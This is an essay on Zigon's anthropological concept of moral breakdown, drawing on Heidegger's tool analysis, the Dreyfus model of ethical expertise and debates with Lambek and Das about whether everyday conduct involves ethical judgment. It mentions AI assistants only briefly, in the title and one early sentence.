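# Moral breakdown: how unreflective everyday morality turns into explicit ethical reflection, and what AI assistants do to that shift

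## The anthropological question and Heidegger's account of tools

A moral breakdown is an interruption of routine conduct that makes a person step back and consider what to do. The anthropologist Jarrett Zigon, who proposed the concept in 2007, argued that people mostly treat one another acceptably without reflecting on it, and that deliberate moral thought begins only when something interrupts them. For example, a shopkeeper hands out correct change all morning without thinking about it. Then a customer pays with a fifty, plainly believing it to be a twenty, and the shopkeeper has to decide whether to point out the mistake. Zigon calls the unthinking conduct "morality" and the thinking that the interruption prompts "ethics".

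The theory also bears on the design of AI assistants, because an assistant's reply can keep a user's routine going or interrupt it with a moral question the user never asked. But Zigon developed the theory because anthropologists had trouble saying what counts as morality in a society. His answer borrowed from Martin Heidegger's description of a craftsman whose tool fails.

### A subject without a field

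Anthropologists wrote about morality for most of the twentieth century without developing a distinct anthropology of morality. In *Ethics / morality*, the Cambridge anthropologist James Laidlaw (2017) traces this gap mainly to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who wanted to replace "speculative" moral philosophy with a science of moral facts.

Durkheim argued, roughly, that human beings are born with egoistic, biological desires that they cannot govern alone, and that they live well only as functioning members of a society, whose rules restrain those desires. People follow the rules willingly because the rules feel sacred. Believers have called the source of that authority God, but Durkheim held that it is society itself, which people feel most directly in ritual. He noticed that this was close to Immanuel Kant's account of the moral law, with society as the lawgiver. But Kant had puzzled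 over how a creature subject to cause and effect could also be free. That problem doesn't arise in Durkheim's version, where freedom is only a matter of how willingly people do what society already requires of them.

If the moral and the social are the same thing, an ethnographer who has described a people's marriage rules, ancestor rites and witchcraft accusations has already described their morality and has nothing further to ask about it. Laidlaw finds a similar reduction of morality to social life in American anthropology after Franz Boas, which took morality to be the habits that each culture approves, and among Marxists, who asked how young men, for example, came to obey kinship rules that worked against them. These approaches produced good studies of how shared values hold a group together, but they explained much less about people who doubt those values or face two that they cannot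 both honour. Laidlaw cites eighteen works from 1932 to 1999 in which scholars called for a closer look at ethics, but none started a sustained debate.

### The ethical turn

That changed around 2000, when Michael Lambek, James Faubion and Laidlaw independently wrote programmatic essays within about two years of each other. Anthropologists now speak of an "ethical turn". Laidlaw states the worry about Durkheim explicitly in his 2002 essay. Dyring, Mattingly and Louw, in *The Question of ‘Moral Engines’*, quote its best-known claim, that unless anthropologists take the possibilities of human freedom seriously, their study of ethics will keep collapsing into "general questions of social regularity and social control".

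Two lines of work from this period matter for Zigon. One looks for morality in choice and reasoning. Joel Robbins, for instance, locates the moral where people know they are choosing. The other studies virtue and self-training, drawing on Aristotle (often by way of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre) and on Michel Foucault's late writings about how people work on themselves. In Saba Mahmood's study of pious Muslim women in Cairo, for example, the women veil and pray deliberately so that modesty and devotion will in time come without effort. Cheryl Mattingly's *Two virtue ethics and the anthropology of morality* traces the interest in virtue to an attempt to revise Durkheim's legacy, in which the moral had meant "unreflective norm following".

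Zigon thought that both lines of work were incomplete. Defining morality by conscious choice excludes most of daily life, since on an ordinary day people treat dozens of others decently without deliberating. Work on virtue includes habit, and Zigon shares its interest in dispositions. But it tends to study people who have already taken up a programme of self-improvement, so it does not explain what leads everyone else to begin conscious ethical work, or when that work ends. The idea of a breakdown addresses both gaps by keeping everyday conduct within morality and marking the point at which conscious work begins.

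The drawback of this solution is that by making everyday morality unreflective, Zigon moves back towards the picture that the ethical turn was trying to leave. The breakdown keeps his position distinct from Durkheim's, because in a breakdown someone stops carrying on as usual and has to respond. If the account of that moment is vague or mistaken, little of the difference remains.

Anthropologists also differ in how they use the terms. Laidlaw uses "ethics" and "morality" interchangeably, as do Dyring and colleagues, but Zigon uses them for two different conditions, and a person is in one or the other. Lambek and Veena Das hold that ethics is present throughout ordinary speech and action, while Zigon holds that it is occasional. This disagreement is partly over vocabulary, because Zigon would call much of the conduct they have in mind morality. But they also disagree about the conduct itself,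 since Lambek and Das find judgment in it and Zigon does not.

### Heidegger's hammer

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger asks what it means for anything to be, and begins from the way things turn up in ordinary activity. He starts with a person already busy in a familiar setting, a condition he calls "being-in-the-world". Philosophers since Descartes had tended to start with a mind separate from a world of objects, and then to worry about how to connect them. Michael Wheeler, in the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, explains that the "in" refers to dwelling more than location: a person who lives in a house belongs there, whereas a box in the attic is merely inside it.

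Heidegger's stock example is a hammer. He argues that we learn more about what it is by using it than by staring at it. In use, the carpenter stops noticing the hammer and attends to the thing being built. Heidegger calls a tool used this way *ready-to-hand*. Smooth use still has "its own kind of sight", which he names circumspection, a continuous practical awareness of the surroundings that guides the carpenter's actions. Wheeler likewise describes the absorbed carpenter as aware of the task but not of himself as a subject facing an object.

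A tool is also a tool only in relation to its purposes and the things used with it. Without them, a hammer would be just a piece of metal on a stick. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening things, and fastening them is for keeping out the weather. A pen goes with ink, paper, a blotting pad, a table and a lamp.

Heidegger then distinguishes three kinds of trouble. A damaged tool or unsuitable material becomes *conspicuous*. The user discovers the problem by trying to work with it, without needing to examine its properties. When something needed is missing, the things that remain become *obtrusive*. Nails and a board are useless without the hammer, and the more urgent the job, the more the user notices them. A thing is *obstinate* when it is neither broken nor missing but in the way, such as other business that the person has no time for but must deal with first.

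In each case the trouble reveals something that had gone unnoticed. When a hammer breaks, the carpenter sees what it was for, and with that the whole workshop, which had been in the background all along. The carpenter does not gain a theory of workshops from this. Joan Stambaugh's translation of *Being and Time* attributes the discovery to a practical attention that "gets annoyed by the damaged tool", and the carpenter is annoyed because the job still needs to be done.

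### Disturbed but still engaged

Commentators have drawn from these passages three ways a person can encounter a thing. In *Being-in-the-World* (1991), a commentary that Zigon cites, Hubert Dreyfus describes them in plainer English than the standard translation does.

| Mode | How the person meets the thing | The hammer | Dreyfus's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-to-hand | In smooth use, barely noticing it | Drives the nail | Available |
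| Unready-to-hand | In disturbed use, still trying to get the job done | Is too heavy for this job | Unavailable |
| Present-at-hand | As a detached object with properties | Weighs 22 ounces | Occurrent |

In Wheeler's example, a driver with a puncture experiences the tyre as the thing holding up her journey, not as a lump of rubber with a measurable mass. Whether she changes the wheel or finds a bus, she is still trying to get somewhere. Wheeler treats the unready-to-hand as a spectrum. At one end are quick recoveries that keep the fluency of practised skill. At the other is a mechanic who applies theoretical knowledge of cars but is still engaged in a practical task rather than detached observation.

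Zigon's 2007 summary of Heidegger omits this middle mode. It goes directly from the tool in use to the tool as present-at-hand, so a moral breakdown modelled on that sequence looks like a step out of involvement and into reflection. The shorter version has some support. In the 2025 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Martin Heidegger*, Mark Wrathall lists availableness, occurrentness and human existence as the kinds of being that Heidegger chiefly discusses. He does not list the disturbed tool separately, and he says that in a breakdown "pure occurrentness announces itself". Dreyfus admits that his own reading gives the middle mode more importance "than the immediate text warrants".

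But in the second half of the sentence Wrathall quotes, Heidegger adds that pure presence-at-hand announces itself "but only to withdraw" (in the standard translation of *Being and Time*) into the readiness-to-hand of something that still concerns the user, as when one repairs a thing. On the next page he says that the presence-at-hand all three disturbances bring out is "still bound up in the readiness-to-hand of equipment". Wrathall's list is also a list of kinds of being, and people can meet a thing in several ways while it has only one kind of being.

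When a tool is missing, Heidegger writes, what remains seems to become "just present-at-hand and no more", and the person stands before it helplessly. Dreyfus therefore moves this disturbance to the end of the three and treats it as a total breakdown, after which a person may either stare or start to theorise. So the text does allow a disturbance to end in detachment, but it does not make detachment the normal result, and the omission in Zigon's summary is real.

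In Dreyfus's account of the intermediate steps, people can do a lot of thinking without becoming detached from their work. Most malfunctions cause a moment's surprise and a switch to another way of coping. If something blocks the work for longer, the person begins to act deliberately, paying attention to each movement. If that fails too, the person deliberates, reasoning "if I want this, then I need that", while still absorbed in the job.

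He illustrates the point with a promise. Someone practised at promising does it without following a rule. When a promise goes unfulfilled, the rule that one must keep one's promises comes to mind, along with acceptable excuses, such as having been sick or having seen that keeping the promise would hurt the other person. Nobody could list all the excuses in advance, because each would need exceptions of its own, so the person applying the rule still relies on shared practices that no one has spelled out. This is plainly moral reflection of the kind Zigon's theory is about, and the person doing it has not left the situation.

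Dreyfus also remarks that Heidegger concentrates on breakdown, but deliberate attention also arises when people read instruments, test new equipment or are simply curious. If moral life resembles tool use in this respect, people can reflect on how they treat others even when nothing has gone wrong. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Wheeler reports an argument he made with Massimiliano Cappuccio that wholly transparent use is an ideal that skilled activity rarely or never reaches. Both points make Zigon's distinction between routine and its interruption less clear.

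Laboratory evidence on the shift from smooth to disturbed tool use is scarce. In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) had students use a computer mouse to herd a fleeing dot into the middle of a screen for a minute while counting backwards aloud by threes. About thirty seconds in, the program distorted the link between mouse and pointer for a few seconds. During smooth play, the students' hand movements showed long-range correlations, meaning that fluctuations at one moment stayed related to fluctuations much later. These correlations, which the researchers take as a sign that hand and tool are working as a single system, weakened during the distortion. In a second experiment, the distortion also interfered with the counting.

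Participants stayed engaged in the task through the disturbance while their attention shifted, which fits the middle mode well enough. But the result is weak support for Heidegger in particular, because any theory on which attention is limited predicts that a harder task will interfere with counting. Dotov and colleagues also concede that they measured a drop in attention to the counting but could not show directly that this attention went to the mouse.

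Zigon himself extends the account of tools to morality, and Heidegger gives little help with this. Laidlaw calls Heidegger, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, "almost as much a stranger to ethics in thought as in his life". A hammer's job determines what counts as failure, but conduct towards other people has no single job of that kind. When a customer hands over the wrong note, the shopkeeper's habit of giving correct change still works, and what stops the shopkeeper is a temptation or a scruple. Still, if Heidegger is right that people can stay engaged in an activity when it is disturbed, a moral breakdown need not involve withdrawing to think. It may be only a brief pause with a hand on the open till, which an ethnographer who waits for detached reflection will miss.

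## Zigon's claim that everyday morality is unreflective

Zigon's theory starts with the uneventful hours that make up most of the shopkeeper's morning, before anyone hands over the wrong note. In his 2007 account, morality is a matter of bodily disposition. Over a lifetime, people acquire ways of dealing with others that those others find acceptable, and they act on them without forming an intention beforehand or reflecting on what they do. Zigon calls these dispositions *embodied morality*. The shopkeeper, for example, counts out the change, waits while an old man looks for his coins and says good morning to the next person in the queue.

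The claim that people don't intend such acts is harder to accept than the claim that they don't reflect on them. Zigon (2024) illustrates the lack of intention in *How Is It Between Us?* with Felicity Aulino's ethnography of families who look after ageing relatives in Thailand. Western accounts of care usually focus on what the carer means by it, but Aulino describes care as a bodily practice that people repeat and try to perform correctly. On this view, a daughter who washes her mother properly is caring for her, whatever her motives.

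This sounds much like the *habitus* of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, the dispositions that people absorb by growing up in a particular social position and that let them act fittingly without following rules. Zigon says embodied morality differs because it is a relation with other people and because it stays open to change. The point about change is weak, since Bourdieu also allowed that experience could modify the habitus. On change, the two differ mostly in purpose. Bourdieu wanted to explain why social divisions persist, while Zigon wants to explain how a person can come out of a breakdown with slightly different habits. The point about relation matters more to the theory. If morality exists in how two people deal with each other, either of them can disturb it, so a customer's mistake can interrupt a shopkeeper who has done nothing out of the ordinary.

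Zigon also had evidence from his fieldwork in Moscow. People there considered themselves and others to be moral most of the time, so they rarely thought about morality. This supports the modest claim that people seldom think about morality when their dealings are going well, but it doesn't show that they act without judgment. People can make judgments without deliberating, as fluent speakers do when they notice a grammar mistake at once despite rarely thinking about grammar.

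The finding also seems at odds with Zigon's 2024 recollection that in the same period, the late 1990s and early 2000s, the media and people in everyday conversation often claimed that Russians had lost their moral bearings. Both observations could be true, because people can believe that their country is in moral decline while thinking well of themselves and everyone they know, but in that case they were still talking about morality fairly often.

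### What counts as habit

The 2024 book suggests how Zigon might deal with such talk. He accepts that people think in everyday life, but he counts most of their thoughts as habits, like the gestures that go with them. Someone meeting a stranger holds out a hand, says "nice to meet you" and perhaps thinks something equally standard. Even a moral assessment can be a stock phrase. Someone asked how things are with a friend may answer "good" without considering the question. Complaints about the nation's morals could be stock phrases too.

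This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because a person who reports having had a moral thought at work is no longer a counterexample. Zigon needs some way to tell a habitual thought from a reflective one. His description of breakdown provides a test, which is whether the person asks if this is really what they want to be doing or saying, and notices that they could do something else. A lot of ordinary tact is borderline by this test. For example, a guest who thinks of leaving, but sees that the host is enjoying the conversation and stays for another drink, has briefly considered an alternative.

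Zigon also revises the idea that a community shares its moral habits. Each person's dispositions come from a particular history of relations with others, so no two people have the same ones. But people mostly deal with others whose lives resemble their own, and they mistake the resemblance for something shared. Zigon therefore puts "sharedness" in quotation marks and says "shades of similarity" is a better description.

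One of Zigon's Vancouver stories illustrates this, though he tells it to make a point about hospitality. Teresa, a drug user who had been homeless for three years, invited him to see her new apartment. She asked whether she could get him anything, as any host might, and then listed things from her own life: tranquilizers, aspirin, weed, acid and coke. Zigon reads the aspirin as standing for whatever else he might need.

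As in 2007, Zigon reserves ethics in the book for breakdowns, when people stop to think. But he also says that people keep everyday life going by doing "ethically interpretive work", which covers over the differences between them, and elsewhere he describes ethics as "ongoing attunement", a continual adjustment to other people and to the situation. This is a problem because ethics can't be both occasional and continual. If people are adjusting to one another all the time, their routine conduct is more alert than "unreflective" suggests. It would be closer to the practical awareness that guides Heidegger's carpenter than to a reflex.

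### Three strands

Embodied morality is one of three strands that Zigon distinguishes. *Institutional morality* is the official teaching of organisations, such as Catholic moral theology or international human rights doctrine. *Public discourses of morality* include philosophical traditions, the lessons families teach and admirable characters in novels. Zigon calls the mixture of these strands in a given situation a *moral assemblage*. People encounter pieces of it, which may conflict, and describe the result as one coherent morality only afterwards.

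Zigon cites Sylvia Tidey's study of Indonesian civil servants as an example. Their relatives expect help from them, but some of that help counts as corruption under international rules on good governance. The national government tries to follow those rules while acknowledging the obligations to family. On this view, a routine can fail without anyone having bad habits, because habits that are good at a family gathering may cause trouble at the office.

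The three strands also limit Zigon's claim. People in everyday life are surrounded by explicit moral talk, such as sermons, codes of conduct and family advice, but he claims they mostly get by without consulting it. He puts family teaching among the public discourses, yet much of it must somehow turn into disposition as children grow up, and his general idea of a life history does little to explain how. Hubert Dreyfus, the commentator on Heidegger, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, had worked out a detailed answer by 1990.

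### Ethical expertise

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991) argue in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* that most everyday ethical conduct is unreflective, like changing the subject because someone is embarrassed or grabbing the hand of a child in danger, and that people learn it the way they learn to drive or play chess. They begin with such acts, which the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum noticed in 1955 and then set aside, whereas moral philosophers usually begin with judgments, in which someone steps back from a situation, weighs it up and gives reasons.

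| Stage | How the learner acts | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies fixed rules to features that anyone can recognise | Changes gear at a set speed |
| Advanced beginner | Follows maxims that make sense only after some experience | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan and attends only to what matters for it | Works out that the car is going too fast for the bend, then decides what to do |
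| Proficient | Sees the problem at once but still has to choose a response | Senses that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees the problem and responds without choosing | Lifts a foot off the accelerator |

To test whether chess experts can do without analysis, the brothers had the international master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers, presented as beeps at about one number a second. Kaplan more than held his own over several games. The trial was informal and tested only one player, but it suggests that strong play can continue while the player is consciously calculating something else. It has no direct bearing on ethics, as the brothers acknowledge. They argue only that if the model of skill is right, and if ethical conduct is a skill, then ethical conduct should develop in the same way.

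Their example is a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where the child's friend is, and the child tells the truth. After the friend dies, the child feels guilt and regret, and adopts a maxim that allows lying when the truth might get someone seriously hurt. That maxim will fail in some cases too. With enough experience, the child learns to tell the truth or lie as the situation requires, without consulting either rule.

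On this account, skill makes breakdowns rarer. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought the better people are, the more often new and complicated situations will perplex them. The Dreyfuses reply that wide experience makes complicated situations familiar. They quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment or so later. When ethical experts do hesitate, they usually look for more information or re-examine how they came to see the situation as they do. They use abstract principles only when a case is unlike anything they have met, such as deciding whom to save in a lifeboat. The Dreyfuses expect the resulting decisions to be crude.

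Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the model to side with Carol Gilligan against Lawrence Kohlberg in a dispute in psychology. Kohlberg had ranked people's moral development by how they reasoned about dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that he cannot afford but that would save his wife's life. He gave the highest scores to people who reasoned from universal principles, for example that the right to life outweighs the right to property. Gilligan objected that this marked down people, many of them women, who asked for more detail about Heinz and his wife or looked for a way to keep everyone on good terms. The brothers argued that experts ask for more detail, and that being unable to state a principle is no sign of immaturity, since no theory or rule explains a chess master's move either. By that standard, the Muscovites who rarely thought about morality may have done so because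 they were good at it.

Zigon doesn't draw this conclusion. He writes that embodied morality need not be good in any particular way. Following Hannah Arendt, who studied how easily ordinary people adapted to Nazi and Soviet rule, he thinks such habits offer little protection against evil. On his theory, a day without moral hesitation shows only that nothing interrupted the routine, while for the Dreyfuses it may be a mark of maturity.

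Zigon's caution looks right, because the Dreyfuses have trouble saying what ethical success is. A chess player wins or loses and a driver takes the bend or skids, but they say that expert performance in ethics seems to be whatever people already accepted as ethical experts do and approve. They admit that this is circular, though not viciously so. But in a community whose respected members humiliate their servants, a learner who came to do the same without thinking would meet this standard. *Dreyfus on expertise* similarly criticizes Hubert Dreyfus's general account of skill for assuming that experts shed their prejudices and ideologies during training. The brothers say that people may legitimately question whether their society's customs are just, but add that such criticism needs its own justification, which their model does not supply.

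Still, the Dreyfus model may describe some of Zigon's own fieldwork better than his theory does. At a syringe exchange in New York where he worked, the rule was one new syringe for each used one, with extras for anyone who had a sufficient reason. In practice, Zigon found, whoever was on duty accepted almost any reason, such as a trip to see family. The Dreyfuses would see the worker as an expert who no longer relies on the rule. Zigon calls the exchange "very simple and routine", yet he also treats it as a response to an ethical demand, and in his theory such a demand sets off a breakdown. Either the worker has a small breakdown every time someone asks for extra syringes, or workers can respond to the particular person while following a routine. The second reading is more natural, and it means that unreflective conduct can be perceptive, though not necessarily good.

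### Comfort and anxiety

Zigon calls this smooth, mostly unquestioned way of living *existential comfort*. In *The Subject of Virtue*, Laidlaw took comfort to mean a "comfortable confidence of being able routinely to do the right thing", and Zigon quotes the phrase to reject it. Laidlaw's reading would make the theory hard to believe, since many people carry on as usual while frightened or while suspecting that what they do is wrong.

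Zigon replies that by "comfort" he means effortless absorption in one's world, and that people absorbed in this way could just as well be anxious. For many of the Russians he knew, uncertainty about what things meant and who they were had become normal after the Soviet collapse. He adds that the Latin root of "comfort" suggests strength together, or perseverance, so comfort is something people maintain with one another and need not be pleasant.

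This answers Laidlaw, since a person who has worried about money every day for ten years may do it without effort. But the Russian example creates another problem. Zigon describes that world as one of "disorientation and questioning", yet he holds that questioning begins with a breakdown. If people can question things out of habit, an observer cannot recognise routine by the absence of questions, and would have to find out whether a particular question had made anyone stop.

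The reply also weakens Zigon's explanation of why people work through a breakdown. He holds that the aim of ethics is existential comfort, which people in a breakdown are trying to regain. People have an obvious reason to want comfort in the everyday sense. But if comfort can include chronic anxiety, they regain only the ability to carry on without stopping. That seems a plausible aim for a shopkeeper with a queue at the till, but less so for someone whose routine is miserable.

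### Morality or embodied culture

If routine conduct can be anxious, wrong and full of passing thoughts, it is fair to ask why Zigon calls it morality. Boas's successors had already equated morality with the habits that a culture approves. Zigon drops the assumption that people share these habits and doesn't require the habits to be good, so they count as moral largely because people take them for granted. He comes close to conceding this when he writes that embodied morality is "just one's average everyday way of being in the world with others". That description covers shaking hands, queuing and how far apart people stand on a train.

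Zigon can answer that culture belongs to groups, whereas each person's embodied morality is unique. That is a real difference in who has the habits, but it doesn't help to pick out the moral ones. Describing embodied morality as a relation with others doesn't help much either, because most of culture is also a relation with others, and Zigon's final chapter extends ethical relations to animals, the climate and even rocks. The 2007 idea that moral conduct is acceptable to other people does limit which habits count as moral, but it makes social approval the test of morality, which was Durkheim's view.

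Lambek and Das, by contrast, find judgment in habitual conduct too. They argue that an action cannot be separated from the concepts that give it its point, which would make the action ethical whether or not anyone stops to think. Laidlaw notes, however, that critics have asked whether finding ethics in all human action also makes ethics indistinguishable from the social again.

A better defence of Zigon would define moral habits by how they can go wrong. The shopkeeper's way of giving change is moral because it can wrong a customer, while the way the shopkeeper stacks the coins is not moral unless someone objects to it. This definition separates morality from the rest of culture, but it makes the concept depend on breakdowns. An ethnographer would have to work backwards from interruptions to learn which habits had mattered, and would not identify a cruelty as a moral matter if nobody in the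 society had ever questioned it.

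## Whether everyday conduct really runs without reflection

In *The ethical turn in anthropology* (2014), Didier Fassin describes two common explanations of why people act morally. One is that they follow their society's rules, out of ingrained routine or fear of punishment. The other is that they decide to, because they have thought the matter through or are trying to change themselves. Zigon accepts both, holding that people act from routine for most of the day and make moral decisions during breakdowns.

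This commits him to the claim that people get through the uneventful parts of the day without moral reflection. Lambek and Das object that the routine itself contains ethical judgment. Scholars of religion point out that many people's routines are full of explicit rules. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about what people actually do, and psychologists have collected figures relevant to the second question.

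### Judgment without deliberation

*Four Lectures on Ethics* (Lambek, Das and colleagues, 2015) contains a separate account of ethics by each author. Lambek's depends on what he calls criteria, the shared standards by which people recognise something as a promise, an insult or a gift. Nobody can act, or make sense of what someone else is doing, without them.

People put criteria into force by speaking and by performing rituals. Lambek draws here on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that ritual reverses the usual relation between words and facts. A weather report is true if it matches the weather, but after a wedding the couple's conduct has to match their vow. What they do with other people can then count as keeping the vow or breaking it, even on days when neither of them thinks about it.

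Lambek compares this with grammar. Anything a person does can be judged right or wrong, just as anything a person says can be judged grammatical or not. He doesn't mean that people usually do right or that they start from a code. In his view, rules, precepts and philosophical systems come later, like "the periodic condensation of the air we breathe".

Zigon could accept this whole argument and still call unreflective conduct morality, because an act can be open to judgment when the person doing it isn't judging anything. A speaker can make a grammatical mistake without noticing, and a shopkeeper can give the right change while thinking about lunch. Lambek himself draws this distinction when he calls his analysis of criteria "infraethical", meaning that it concerns what makes ethical discernment possible and necessary, rather than particular judgments.

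Lambek half expects this, remarking that people who write about ethics are "not all talking about exactly the same thing". He uses "ethical" and "moral" interchangeably and prefers "ethical" mainly because it is the older word. He distrusts dividing the field between the two words, because an author who does so may end up treating the halves as separate things in the world.

Das disagrees with Zigon about substance as well as vocabulary. In *What does ordinary ethics look like?*, Das (2015) suspects that scholars miss the ethics in everyday life because they are looking for "moral breakdown or heroic achievement". Her own examples are less dramatic. In one, from Clara Han's fieldwork among poor families in Santiago, Chile, a neighbour sees that a child is hungry and that the mother cannot ask for food, and gives the child a meal without a word.

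The neighbour has to take in the hunger, the mother's position and perhaps the embarrassment that an open offer of charity would cause, though Das doesn't suggest that the neighbour deliberates. The neighbour is exercising judgment, which is more than Lambek's argument requires. This resembles what the Dreyfus brothers meant by ethical expertise. Das accordingly rejects the idea that habit is mechanical repetition and places habit somewhere between activity and passivity. She also complains of an "overdrawn contrast" between unreflective habit and moral breakdown, and Zigon counts this remark among the criticisms of his own idea.

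The neighbour's meal is a counterexample if by "unreflective" Zigon means that people act blindly, but not if he means only that they don't stop to ask whether to act differently. His 2007 account allows both readings, but by 2024 he describes people as continually adjusting to one another, which fits only the second.

Das's case of Manju, who lives in a poor neighbourhood of Delhi, is harder to classify. Manju's eldest son married against his parents' wishes, and within two days the bride ran off with another man, taking the wedding jewellery. A year and a half later she was back, sitting on the doorstep with a baby daughter. Her lover had left her and her parents had turned her out. Manju was furious, but after a few hours she let them in because she could not bear to think that the woman might have to turn to prostitution, or that the girl might grow up to be abused. She added that she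 would have refused if the baby had been a boy, since her daughter-in-law deserved to be punished.

In Das's view, this story describes a decision only if someone tells it backwards. Manju spoke of the pressure she felt when she saw the two of them, and did not describe choosing between norms. Das has reason to be wary of the word "choice", because she once wrote that a widow named Asha had made one and came to doubt that description fifteen years later.

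Still, Manju's remark about a boy shows what decided the matter for her. Her routine had stopped, and for several hours she could have decided either way. The case does little to weaken Zigon's argument, because it meets his test for a breakdown and her thinking followed the interruption, as he would expect. The neighbour in Santiago is a better example for Das, because nothing in ordinary life had to stop there.

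Recordings of ordinary talk offer limited evidence about uneventful hours. In Lambek's 2010 collection *Ordinary Ethics*, Sidnell analyses a short conversation among friends to bring out the moral side of all social interaction. An analysis like this can show people excusing themselves or holding one another to account in passing, but not how much thought they gave to it. One conversation is also a small basis for a claim about all social interaction.

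The anthropologist Webb Keane defines ethical life without requiring reflection. His 2014 comment on Laidlaw is titled *Freedom, reflexivity, and the sheer everydayness of ethics*, and his 2015 book, as quoted by Das, defines ethical life as those aspects of people's actions, and of their sense of themselves and others, that are not "the means to some further ends". A shopkeeper who simply wouldn't dream of cheating falls within this definition, with or without any thought. One who gives honest change only to keep customers does not, and neither does someone who reflects at length on how to avoid getting caught. Keane sorts conduct by what people value for its own sake and Zigon by whether they have stopped to think, so their definitions differ without contradicting each other.

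### Zigon's reply

Zigon argued in *An ethics of dwelling and a politics of world-building* (2014) that ordinary ethics ends up equating morality with all social activity, and that it explains morality only with existing concepts from Western moral philosophy.

The first charge is partly fair. Lambek's answer to the Durkheimian version is that criteria let people criticise their society's norms as well as follow them, so ethics isn't the same as obligation. The complaint remains that a concept covering everything from a greeting to an act of political courage doesn't distinguish very much. But Zigon can't easily make this complaint, because his own concept of embodied morality is about as broad, and only what he calls "ethics" is narrow.

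The second charge fits Das's lecture poorly. The lecture appeared a year later and interprets Manju through the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic, in which a king names noncruelty as the highest form of right conduct. In one of the epic's examples, a parrot refuses to leave its tree after a hunter's arrow has withered it, although trees with fruit and flowers stand nearby. Das thinks Manju showed the same faithfulness to someone whom chance had attached to her. Das does take "criteria" and "forms of life" from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, but Zigon also takes his central concepts from Europeans, namely Heidegger, Løgstrup and Emmanuel Levinas.

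In his 2024 book, Zigon returns to another argument from the same article. He reads ordinary ethicists as saying that people come into the world with a built-in procedure for acting rightly, which Lambek calls criteria and Das calls grammar. When people apply such a procedure to a stranger, he says, they turn the stranger into a version of themselves.

Zigon models his alternative on conversation, drawing on Levinas's view that another person is always more than any idea we have of them. We cannot know what someone will say until they say it, so we have to listen before we answer, and we have stopped listening if we answer that the same thing happened to us.

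Zigon is responding to a passage where Das suggests that people can make room for others by projecting "bits and pieces of our life" onto them. One of her examples is Aaron, a young man from near Manchester whom the anthropologist Katherine Smith met. As a protest over Muslim women's face veils, Aaron wore a balaclava to his local pubs on Sundays and told the landlords it was his religion. Das wonders whether people like him could have related differently to their Muslim neighbours if they had looked for connections with their own lives. Zigon worries that the neighbours would then be welcome only to the extent that they resembled Aaron.

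That is a reasonable worry about how to treat strangers, but it doesn't settle whether everyday conduct contains judgment. Zigon's claim that Das and Lambek assume a built-in procedure would bear on that question, but it looks wrong. Das says that concepts are "grown within" forms of life, and Lambek denies that people are programmed to tell good from bad by universal criteria. Zigon could make the weaker claim that both assume a general capacity to use criteria, whatever those are, and Lambek does think that everyone has to act by some criteria. But a capacity to learn standards is much less than a ready-made method for acting rightly.

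Das also gives an example of someone learning them, from Sylvain Perdigon's fieldwork in the Palestinian refugee camps of Tyre, in Lebanon. A woman he calls T. remembered working out, as a child, which gifts a poor family could accept. Her mother and brothers politely refused clothes, money or meat that neighbours brought during Ramadan, though it upset them. Second-hand clothes from her older brother's best friend were acceptable. Another visitor used to put a coin behind her ear and pretend it was calling her to take it. She searched her family's faces for a sign of what to do but found none.

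Zigon's account of moral habits lacks this kind of detail about how a family's standards become a child's dispositions. T.'s case also complicates his view of when people reflect. The visits were routine and nobody else in the room seems to have noticed a problem, yet T. was clearly asking herself what she ought to do. Zigon can call that a breakdown, since she could no longer rely on routine. If so, children must have breakdowns constantly, and these breakdowns become rarer only as the dispositions form.

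In the 2024 chapter, Zigon also finds it odd that ordinary ethicists treat deliberating, making things explicit and invoking rules as if they lay outside ordinary life, when "we never escape the ordinary". In his own view, a breakdown happens within everyday life, which largely removes his dispute with Das over where reflection belongs. But he still describes these reflective activities as "occasional", so he holds that people do reflect in the course of ordinary life, but not often.

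### Rules as part of the routine

Many religious people encounter explicit moral guidance several times a day. Alava, Clarke and Gusman, in *Beyond Self-Fashioning and Freedom*, argue that anthropologists of ethics have neglected this. Lambek, for example, describes ordinary ethics as "relatively tacit, grounded in agreement rather than rule". They say that scholars who do discuss moral rules, such as Zigon, have often concentrated on upheavals in which people suddenly feel the rules keenly. Yet rules about prayer, dress and food are also "a taken-for-granted part of everyday life for millions of people".

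Zigon can accommodate much of this, because a person can follow an explicit rule without thinking about it. Someone who has never eaten pork walks past it in the supermarket without recalling the prohibition, let alone considering breaking it. In Zigon's terms, a piece of institutional morality has become embodied.

Morgan Clarke's fieldwork with a Shi'i Muslim community in Britain shows both the extent and the limits of reflection in everyday conduct. Keeping religious rules is often difficult there because the surrounding society isn't organised for it. Some of the people Clarke met felt a "grinding tension" about this, while others were serene. Some treated the rules as a discipline for becoming better people. Others kept to the letter of the law to stay safe from sin, and for them obeying could be easy, because it spared them from wrestling with the issue themselves. An explicit rule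 can therefore mean less reflection, which fits Zigon's account of everyday morality as unreflective.

People under tension fit Zigon's theory less well. He could say that they have frequent breakdowns because their habits come from a different setting than their offices and canteens. But tension that continues from day to day no longer interrupts the routine. It resembles the habitual questioning of the Russians he knew after the Soviet collapse, which his theory also has trouble classifying.

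Conscious rule-following poses a further difficulty. A shopper reads a list of ingredients, finds gelatine, remembers the rule against it and puts the packet back. This isn't embodied morality, because the shopper has thought about what to do. But it doesn't seem to be ethics either, since Zigon writes in 2024 that an ethical response is not "the mere application of a rule or criteria". A large part of religiously observant life fits neither category. This is the strongest objection to the claim that explicit moral thought begins with a breakdown, because the shopper may check labels every week without anything having gone wrong.

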